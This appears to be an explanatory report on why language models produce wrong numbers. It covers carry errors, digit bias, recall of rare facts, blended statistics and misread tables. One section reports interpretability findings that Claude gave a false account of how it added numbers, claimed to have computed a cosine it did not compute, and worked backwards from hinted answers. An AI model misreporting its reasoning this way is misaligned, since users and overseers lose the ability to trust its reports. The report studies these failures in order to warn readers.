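Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the column totals before any carrying. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. Wen and colleagues suppose that the language model works with Φ plus a small random error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They call this the noisy quantisation model, where quantisation means converting a continuous value to one of a few fixed values.

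In 145 + 254 = 399, the hundreds digits add up to 3, and the tens and units digits each add up to 9. The potential Φ at the hundreds digit is therefore 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, which rounds down to a carry of 0, so the first digit is 3. But an error of just 0.01 can raise Φ to 1.00, which gives a carry of 1. The first digit then becomes 4, and the model writes 499.

If σ is 0.05, an upward error of at least 0.01 happens about 42% of the time. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, by contrast, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Changing the carry would take an error of about 0.5 in either direction, or about ten times σ, which would almost never happen.

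In general, if δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the model predicts that

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x. One term covers missed carries and the other covers carries that should not be there. The error rate should be high when Φ is near a whole number and low in between, so a graph of it looks like a row of bathtubs.

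The part of Φ after the decimal point matches the remaining digits of the correct answer, which are 99 after the 3 in 399 and 51 after the 6 in 651. A digit is therefore at risk when the digits after it are close to 99 or 00. This makes a total just above or just below a round number harder than an ordinary one, and a slip in its first digit can produce a large error. For example, answering 499 instead of 399 is 25% too high.

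The 42% is only an illustration, because the value of 0.05 comes from much harder problems and Wen and colleagues treat the noise as specific to the task. A model that got 99% of sums like 145 + 254 right would need a σ of about 0.004.

### Testing the carry explanation

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The rate of off-by-one errors rose sharply near whole-number values of Φ and was lowest halfway between them. The formula explained about 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05.

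This pattern alone doesn't prove that the model uses a continuous quantity. A model that looked only one or two columns ahead would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers, because that is where later columns decide the carry. For more direct evidence, the researchers moved hidden states along the line between "carry 1" and "carry 2" and watched for the written digit to change. It changed after a shift of about 0.1 to 0.3 in borderline cases and about 0.5 in clear ones. They reported this test for one type of column in one position, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

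They also used the idea to correct mistakes. One probe reads the column total from the final hidden state and another reads the carry potential. If the digit the model is about to write does not fit the column total with any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential, the method replaces it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. The method left about 98% of the correct digits unchanged and fixed about 30% of the wrong ones, while prompting the model again fixed almost none.

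The improvement is small, but a variation on the method shows that the model adds each column well and mainly gets the carry wrong. When the researchers supplied the true carry and let the probe read the column total, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column total and let the probe read the carry.

All this applies most directly to models with single-digit tokens. Wen and colleagues expect something similar in models that group digits into chunks, but they have not shown it.

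### Multiplication goes wrong differently

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so it might produce the same kind of error. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) checked this in October with 16,991 problems, from 1-digit by 1-digit up to 3-digit by 4-digit. They gave five small models a bare prompt, such as "47 × 36 =", and at most ten tokens for the answer, which left no room to write out the steps.

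The carry explanation failed for two-digit multiplication, where even the best-fitting version of Wen and colleagues' formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rate worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74). Bolton and colleagues think this is because a multiplication mixes several partial products. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential always stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17 in the tens column, which adds up to 81 + 81 = 162 plus 8 carried from the units. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries rose, but the errors did not cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number.

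When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was usually odd if the right one was odd, and even if the right one was even. This happened in 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits. Random wrong digits would do this 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits are odd or even like the right one.

| Model | Products exactly right | Wrong tens digits that match the right one in being odd or even |
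|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit the idea of separate circles. But a whole number's parity depends only on its last digit, so a circle of period 2 for the whole product would not help with the tens digit. The model would need a parity signal for each digit, or a circle of period 20, and the researchers have not yet looked inside the models for either. The pattern was absent from Llama and Gemma. Their accuracy may have been too low for the pattern to show, or it may be peculiar to Qwen.

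The size of the errors matters more to someone who uses the answers. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. Suppose a model gives 47 × 36 as 1,672 instead of 1,692. The answer is about the right size and its last digit is correct, so it passes the two quick checks people usually make. The user would have to redo the multiplication to find the mistake.

### A bias towards small digits

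Some errors may come more from which digits are common in text than from the calculation. In many real datasets, such as populations and business accounts, numbers begin with small digits more often than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely follow this pattern, and asked whether models learn it.

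One test of digit bias covered seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, simple equations and number sequences, with over 1,000 examples of each. Every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so an unbiased model should write each digit about 10% of the time. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. The other open models also overused small digits. In Mistral's wrong answers, the bias towards small digits was even stronger at the first incorrect digit, where the distribution of digits closely followed Benford's law.

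The preference appeared mainly in the last few layers. Some neurons there favour particular digits, and the strength of these preferences correlated strongly (0.949) with the digits' frequency in the training text. To test whether such neurons cause errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. In one example, a model had correctly reached 366k = 5856 but then gave k as 161. With the neurons off, it gave the correct answer, 16.

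Switching off the neurons had little overall effect on accuracy. Across four models and four kinds of problem, it corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of all answers, but it also made some correct answers wrong. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.42 percentage points to a gain of 1.34. When Mistral calculated roots, the share of 1s in its answers fell by about half, from 21.64% to 10.70%, but its accuracy did not improve. The bias therefore affects some answers but does not seem to cause most of the errors.

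Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They do not claim to have proved that the training text causes the bias; proving that would require training models on altered text. If larger models share the bias, it would matter most when a model has little other information on which to base a number. It would also be hard to notice, since real business figures are skewed in the same direction.

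### When the explanation does not match the calculation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a reason not to rely on a model's answer when you ask how it reached a figure. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, without writing out any steps, through two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

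This resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in a much smaller model, with one process for size and another for digits. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but developed its own way of calculating during training.

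In this case the answer was right and the false explanation did no harm. More worryingly, when the researchers posed a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated its answer, but they found no sign of a calculation inside the model. Such an answer is a confabulated number with a false account of its origin. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the suggested answer.

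The tracing method captures only part of what happens in a model, so the model may have done a calculation that the trace doesn't show. Still, an explanation given after the fact is poor evidence for a figure. A formula and its inputs are more useful because the reader can redo the calculation, even if the model didn't do it that way.

### Arithmetic without a calculator

Language models now have little trouble with simple addition and subtraction. Phi 4, which has 15 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading models, made no mistakes when adding numbers below 500 or subtracting numbers below 1,000. Long numbers, multiplication and calculations with several steps are still difficult. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have improved and often use a calculator for larger problems, but still make mistakes.

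Without a calculator, a model is much more accurate when it writes out its working, as Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication test of GPT-5 showed. The research on carrying suggests why. A model that writes 399 straight away has to estimate the carry into the first digit. If it first writes 5 + 4 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9, it can read from its own text that nothing carries. Similarly, it can split 47 × 36 into 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the results. Each step is small enough to get right almost every time, and the model no longer has to hold the intermediate results in its hidden states.

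Written working can still contain mistakes, but the reader can see them. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a model correctly simplified an equation to −5240 = 524p, then copied the number as −5241 in the next line. In another, a model changed 14100 to 14110 while restating the question. These were small models, but any model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer calculation.

The loan payment from the first section shows how much one digit can matter. The formula uses 1.006 to the power of −120, which is about 0.4878, and gives a payment of $2,811 a month. If a model wrote 0.4978 instead, it would get $2,867. That payment is only 2% too high and looks just as reasonable, but the error adds up to more than $6,700 over ten years.

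## Recalling a figure from training

The model in the loan example recalled the 7.2% interest rate instead of calculating it. A recalled figure can be wrong because the right one never appeared in the training text, or because it appeared and the model fails to reproduce it.

### Why true text can still produce false answers

A model trained only on true statements can still write false ones, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, so whatever makes statements hard to judge also leads a model to write false ones.

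For the judging task, imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can sort this pile because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The theorem is

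err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the pile that the rule mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the source.

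The proof treats the two possible kinds of mislabelling separately:

- **An error labelled valid.** The model gives this error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile. So the model writes it more than twice as often as it turns up in the pile.
- **A true statement labelled an error.** The model gives this statement too little probability. If δ is zero, the statements below the threshold still get the right total probability, so what the true ones lack must go to something else down there. True statements can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, and errors get the rest.

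A birthday that never appears in the training text is a good test of the bound. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. This label is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half the examples, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

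Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model can learn to recognise "Greatings" as an error without having seen that exact mistake, so err_iiv is small and the theorem allows a model to spell well. The 2025 version of the paper, from OpenAI, adds that the result comes from fitting a model to a finite sample of text and does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on the network's design.

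### Facts that appear only once

Applying this to a kind of fact requires an estimate of how much of it the training text left out. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which bases the estimate on the share of mentions whose fact appears only once. Suppose the text gives a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthdays drawn from the same source would belong to people whose birthdays the text has not given.

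For arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern, their result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for chance. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. With enough examples and a calibrated model, then, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

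The errors come from facts the model never saw, and the once-seen facts only indicate how many unseen facts there are. A model could memorise every once-seen fact and still make these errors. The second half of the theorem describes a procedure whose error rate is no higher than about sr.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model that lacks a fact still abstains only about as often as its training text does. Models rarely make mistakes about widely repeated facts, such as the capitals of countries. For these facts the singleton rate (sr) is close to zero, so the bound is uninformative.

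### From birthdays to revenues

Kalai and colleagues discuss dates, not business figures, so applying the theorem to revenues is an inference. A five-digit revenue figure has 89,999 wrong alternatives, compared with 364 for a birthday. The difference hardly changes the bound, which is already near 100% for an unseen fact, but it cuts the chance of a lucky guess from 1 in 365 to 1 in 90,000.

How often the figure appears in the training text probably matters more. News reports, filings and databases all repeat the annual revenue of a large listed company. A small firm's revenue may appear in one filing or nowhere. Many of the figures people ask about are similarly rare, such as one month's sales, one region's default rate or one cell in a long table.

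A revenue figure is less arbitrary than a birthday, though. The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that facts are independent, and revenues meet neither condition. A bakery with ten employees does not take in $90 million, and last year's revenue is a good guide to this year's. A model can use such patterns to get the number of digits right, and perhaps the first digit, but not the rest. Its wrong revenue figures should therefore fall near the true one, unlike its wrong birthdays, which can fall anywhere in the year.

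### Where the bound stops applying

The theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Later training has a different goal. A model that has learned to answer every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ is too large for the bound to be informative.

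One can object that the theorem describes a model nobody uses, since the chatbot that the firm's owner consults has been through several more stages of training. Kalai and colleagues largely agree, writing that later training should reduce false answers and that a well-aligned model should therefore be poorly calibrated in their sense. I think the result supports a narrower claim than its headline version. Later training can teach a model to abstain or to look a figure up, but practice in abstaining can't supply a figure that was never in the training text. How often models abstain depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

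The result also sets only a minimum for errors. It assumes that there is one way to write each fact, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. It also doesn't explain every invented fact. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though few details of a publication should appear only once, because authors' web pages, journals and other papers all repeat them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database, so a model can also get facts wrong that were in its training data.

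### Facts in the training text that a model fails to reproduce

Invented references are the subject of Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used an automated service to compare the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic databases. Their main analysis covers 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Quality followed an S-shaped curve:

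quality = logistic(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S + constant)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The logistic function turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The two variables explain 60% of the variation in quality. Size accounts for 42 percentage points of that, and topic frequency adds 18. The coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

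The proposed explanation is interference between facts, which overlap because a model stores more of them than its hidden states have dimensions. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less noise. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. According to the fitted curve, a model would have to be about 30 times larger to score 0.90 on the second topic.

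Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given either the original passage up to that point or the passage with its last sentence replaced by a question. It counted as recalled if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the fact in the original direction and two in reverse. The model had to answer a question correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

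The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out reasoning first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly the same share of facts from the least-visited pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited (99.5%), but it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

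The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because storage requires only one success and recall requires four. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers are likely to include it in training. The 95–98% result is not evidence about a figure from one company's filing.

The two studies agree that rare facts are the hardest to recall, even for the largest models. Both are also consistent with the explanation that if a rare fact has a weak signal, the passage it came from may bring it out when a question does not. Smith and colleagues emphasize their finding that larger models recall more, whereas Calderon and colleagues emphasize their finding that size mainly increases what a model stores, and that written reasoning helps it recall stored facts it would otherwise miss.

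In models optimised for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but did not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. So it is worth letting a model reason before it gives a widely published figure. If the model never stored the figure, longer reasoning is more likely to produce a better-argued guess than the correct number.

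### How well one model recalled economic statistics

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in a US Federal Reserve Board working paper titled *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recall the quarterly values of four American economic series going back to the 1940s, without a search engine. They asked for each value ten times and averaged the answers. In early trials the model often gave a range or no answer. They then told it always to give a single number, so the results show how it answers when it cannot abstain.

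The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Consumer price inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
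| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the model recalled the unemployment rate accurately enough for most purposes, but not GDP growth. An error of about one point is large when the economy is growing by 2–3% a year. The model's GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings, and its industrial production figures missed nearly all of them. Part of the difference may be that unemployment moves slowly, so even a figure from the wrong quarter would be close.

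Some errors tended to go in the same direction. The model's figures for GDP growth since the 1980s were about 0.3 percentage points too high on average, and its inflation figures for earlier decades were often 0.5 to 1 point too high.

Errors were larger for earlier decades, perhaps because less text about them is available. But the economy was also more volatile then, which would increase the errors of a method that smooths out swings, however much text the model had. Crane and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

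Accuracy also declined before the April 2024 knowledge cutoff, with errors roughly doubling over the preceding year for most of the series. Press releases cover a new statistic immediately, but books and academic papers about it take months or years to appear, so training data contains less about the last year before a cutoff. Someone who checks only that a figure's date falls before the cutoff may trust the figure too much.

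### Two ways that figures blend

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth soon after a quarter ends, then revise it as more data arrive. Crane and colleagues asked a language model for the fully revised figures for 1980–2019 and compared its answers with both published versions. The weighted average that best fit the answers put 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the weights were 34% on the revised figure and 66% on the first estimate.

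Suppose the first estimate for a quarter was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. With these weights, the model's answer would tend towards 2.6% when the user asks for the revised figure and 2.3% when the user asks for the first estimate, though neither number was ever published. These are only average tendencies, and individual answers were typically more than a percentage point away from the weighted average.

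A model may also blend figures from neighbouring dates. To test this, the researchers asked for the first estimate for a quarter and told the model not to use anything from later quarters. They then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning the difference between actual growth and professional forecasts. If the model followed the instruction, its errors should have been unrelated to that surprise.

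A simple comparison found no relation between the model's figure for the current quarter and growth in the next quarter. After the researchers controlled for current growth, recent growth and the forecasters' expectations, a relation appeared in both 1960–1989 and 1990–2024 (leaving out 2020). When growth in the next quarter was one point higher than expected, the model's figure for the current quarter was about 0.27 points higher in the earlier period and 0.16 points higher in the later one. The relation did not appear when they analysed all the years together, and they call the evidence preliminary. Such leakage of later data into a model's answers would also contaminate tests that ask it to "forecast" past events.

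### Why a blended figure looks right

Training can explain why models blend figures. Articles written just after a quarter give one growth rate for it and later articles give another, often without a clear date, so a model trained to predict this text spreads its probability over both numbers. It does the same with figures for nearby quarters if the context does not tie each one firmly to its date.

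The blend can occur within a single answer or arise from averaging different answers. Crane and colleagues averaged ten answers, so an average of 2.6% could come from ten answers near 2.6% or from six of 3.0% and four of 2.0%. Individual answers about GDP growth did vary, with an average standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points within a quarter. Repeating the question would reveal a blend only if it came from averaging different answers.

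Either way, the recalled figure is close but wrong. It comes from real values in the right series, so it has the usual size and number of decimals, and often the right sign. If lenders charged 6.4% last year and charge 8.0% now, a recalled rate of 7.2% would look reasonable to the firm's owner but be wrong for both years.

A model can also fill a gap in its recall with a usual pattern. Crane and colleagues tested whether the model could tell which statistics were already out on a given day. For a date in early January 2015, it wrongly included the December jobs report. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but that month it came out on the 9th. The model's answer fitted the usual schedule but missed the exception, which a person would need to look up.

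### Scientific values

The same considerations should apply to scientific quantities, though Smith and colleagues note that their curve has not been tested on numbers. Their references do include publication years, and these show that a model can name a real work but get its year wrong. When asked for works on political science, the smallest Llama model gave nine references, eight of which were to the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Larger models also often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong.

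One of the paper's authors co-founded the checking service, which is a reason for some caution. The other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers, who agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings. The service never classified an invented reference as real.

A model should usually recall a physical constant reliably. Textbooks everywhere give the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second, and the value no longer changes. The recommended value of the gravitational constant does change, but the revision from 6.67408 to 6.67430 (× 10⁻¹¹ in SI units) was only 0.003%, so a blend of the two would make little difference in most calculations.

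Material properties are riskier to recall. The strength of a common steel depends on its grade and heat treatment, so the training text contains many correct values for different conditions. A model could give the value for another grade, much as Claude mixed up versions of GDP. For a new alloy, a single paper may contain the only measurement.

Epidemiological rates have both problems. A disease's fatality rate varies with the population, the period and the way researchers count cases, and the rate in a particular outbreak may appear in only one report. A recalled rate is hard to check without a place, date and definition.

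### How well current models recall facts

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and models have improved a great deal since. When the AA-Omniscience test of factual recall launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

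Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts abstentions as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

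Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy. Fable's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. About one in eight of its full answers was wrong.

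Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. If a model with that rate knew 70% of the answers, only about 1% of its responses would be wrong. This is strong evidence that later training can break the link between missing facts and false answers. But a low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%, and a model that always abstained would score 0%.

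The best model for someone who needs a figure depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do. A model with high accuracy supplies more correct figures, while one with a low hallucination rate leaves more questions unanswered but gives fewer wrong figures. Neither score gives the chance that a particular figure is right. The test questions are difficult, and most of the failures described above depend on how often a fact appears in text, so a central bank's headline rate should be safer than these averages suggest, and the revenue of an unlisted firm much less safe.

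## Taking figures from financial, medical and scientific documents

When a user attaches a document, the model doesn't need to remember the figure, because the figure is on the page. The model can still copy the wrong one, or lose its sign or unit. Suppose the firm's accounts include this table:

| | This year ($) | Last year ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 612,000 | 598,000 |
| Gross profit | 187,000 | 182,500 |
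| Operating profit | 41,600 | 46,100 |
| Change in cash | (8,300) | 5,200 |

Accountants write negative amounts in parentheses, so the firm's cash fell by $8,300 this year. A model could misreport the table in several ways:

| Error | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row | Operating profit was $187,000 | That is gross profit |
| Wrong year | Operating profit was $46,100 | That is last year's figure |
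| Wrong unit | Operating profit fell by 4.5% | It fell by $4,500, which is 9.8% |
| Wrong scale | Operating profit was $41.6 million | Many large companies report in thousands, but this firm reports in dollars |
| Lost sign | Cash rose by $8,300 | It fell by that amount |
| Invented filler | Interest payments were $12,400 | The table doesn't give interest payments |

Searching the accounts for each figure's digits would catch the invented interest payment, but not the figures from the wrong row or the wrong year, or the one that lost its sign, because their digits do appear in the table.

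### Company reports

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of reading from annual reports filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They took the section in which managers discuss the year's results, removed a figure from a sentence and asked a model to restore it. They gave the model the section's tables, the sentence introducing each table and the sentences on either side of the gap, and told it whether the answer should be a percentage or an amount. They allowed for rounding and counted "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as the same answer.

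The questions came in two sets. Financial experts chose the smaller set, 300 figures from nine companies, after checking that the tables and text contained enough information to work out each one. Three language models did this checking for the larger set, 2,406 figures from 453 companies, which includes only figures that all three labelled answerable. The table gives those three models' accuracy on the smaller set, then on the larger one.

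| Type of figure | Number of figures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, looked up | 212 / 1,606 | 96.7% / 91.8% | 96.2% / 97.0% | 93.9% / 91.1% |
| One item compared across periods or categories | 58 / 635 | 91.4% / 94.0% | 93.1% / 82.6% | 87.9% / 90.4% |
| Two items combined | 22 / 135 | 95.5% / 96.3% | 81.8% / 94.1% | 72.7% / 77.8% |
| Three or more items, or several steps | 8 / 10 | 75.0% / 90.0% | 37.5% / 80.0% | 37.5% / 30.0% |
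| All | 300 / 2,406 | 95.0% / 91.9% | 93.0% / 95.6% | 89.7% / 89.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets more complex, and that even the best models fail on 10–20% of the hardest calculations. The 10–20% is based on one or two wrong answers out of ten. Over both sets, Gemini got 15 of the 18 hardest calculations right, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six. These results are enough to say that such calculations are harder than look-ups, but 18 is too few to estimate a failure rate. Across the three easier types, GPT-4.1's accuracy falls as complexity increases, while Gemini's does not fall steadily in either set.

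One of Claude's reported results also seems to be a misprint. Its four scores on the large set, weighted by the number of figures of each type, average about 93%, but the reported total is 95.6%.

Some of the errors matter much less than others. On the large set, Gemini got the number itself right 97.8% of the time and lost most of its marks on units. Some of these unit errors would not mislead anyone, because an answer fails the unit check if it leaves out the dollar sign. Errors of scale would mislead readers, since a model that writes "$150" for "$150 million" is wrong by a factor of a million even though it found the right cell. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting scale errors alone would raise the score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 37.0% to 57.7%.

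In the paper's worked case, the missing figure was the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. A table elsewhere in the section listed an 18.1% stake in the same shopping centre and a $7.2 million share of its mortgage. Only Gemini used this information. It divided 7.2 by 0.181 to get a total mortgage of just under $40 million, subtracted that from the price to leave about $22 million of the buyers' own money, and took 90% of that. Claude and GPT-4.1 multiplied correctly but used the wrong quantity, taking 90% of the full price and answering $55.9 million.

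The three models' scores are probably too high, since the large set leaves out every figure that any of them classified as unanswerable. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The test also doesn't measure what a model does when the answer is missing, because every gap in it has an answer.

### When the source gives no figure

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, on examples of financial writing, as a company might do to get a specialist model. They then asked the original and fine-tuned versions to summarise 240 short financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained none, though some gave percentages.

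A summary should contain no amount that its source lacks. Li and Liu looked for unsupported claims at three levels, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion"
- amounts without one, such as "3.3 billion"
- claims that imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

The table gives the share of summaries that a program flagged at each level.

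| Version of the model | Training examples | Currency amounts | Other amounts | Implied claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial language | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial language, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Financial language, finance questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version's currency amounts, but the body gives 90.8%, which matches its count of 218 summaries out of 240.

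The original model did better than its row suggests. Nearly all its flagged currency amounts came from real reports that contained figures, and Li and Liu found that the model had copied these figures correctly and the program had wrongly flagged them as invented. Most of its flagged claims at the third level were faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable". The middle column, however, undercounts unsupported amounts. When two people checked a sample of summaries, the program had missed almost half of the unsupported amounts without a currency that both of them found.

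Training on about 1,000 examples turned a model that almost never invented an amount into one that did so in most of its summaries. The same invented amounts often recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the version trained on financial language, whatever the text was about, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of those by the version also trained on questions and calculations. Neither amount appeared in any of the original model's summaries.

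One of the texts, from a report by the chip maker Nvidia, gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial language wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, and that its operating income had declined. Li and Liu call this "template injection". The model had probably learned from its examples that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, so it supplied them whether or not the source did.

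### Does learning to calculate make it worse?

Li and Liu also claim that training in calculation makes a model invent more. The version trained on calculations had 3,500 training examples and the first fine-tuned version had only 1,000, so the extra training alone could have caused the rise from 82.5% to 90.8%. To check, they trained a control on 3,500 examples of only financial language, the same kind of training the first version had. The control invented currency amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, fewer than the first version. They conclude that the rise came from adding questions and calculations rather than from the amount of training.

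Li and Liu partly acknowledge a flaw in their control model. On synthetic texts it got stuck repeating one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room to invent anything, so its 64.6% is too low. They say this doesn't affect the 26-point gap between the control and the version trained on calculations, but it must, because the gap is measured from the 64.6%. The added training also included 500 questions and answers about financial concepts, so the 2,000 calculation exercises may not account for the whole rise.

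Splitting the results by type of text weakens the claim further:

| Version of the model | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% (mostly false alarms) |
| Financial language | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Financial language, finance questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

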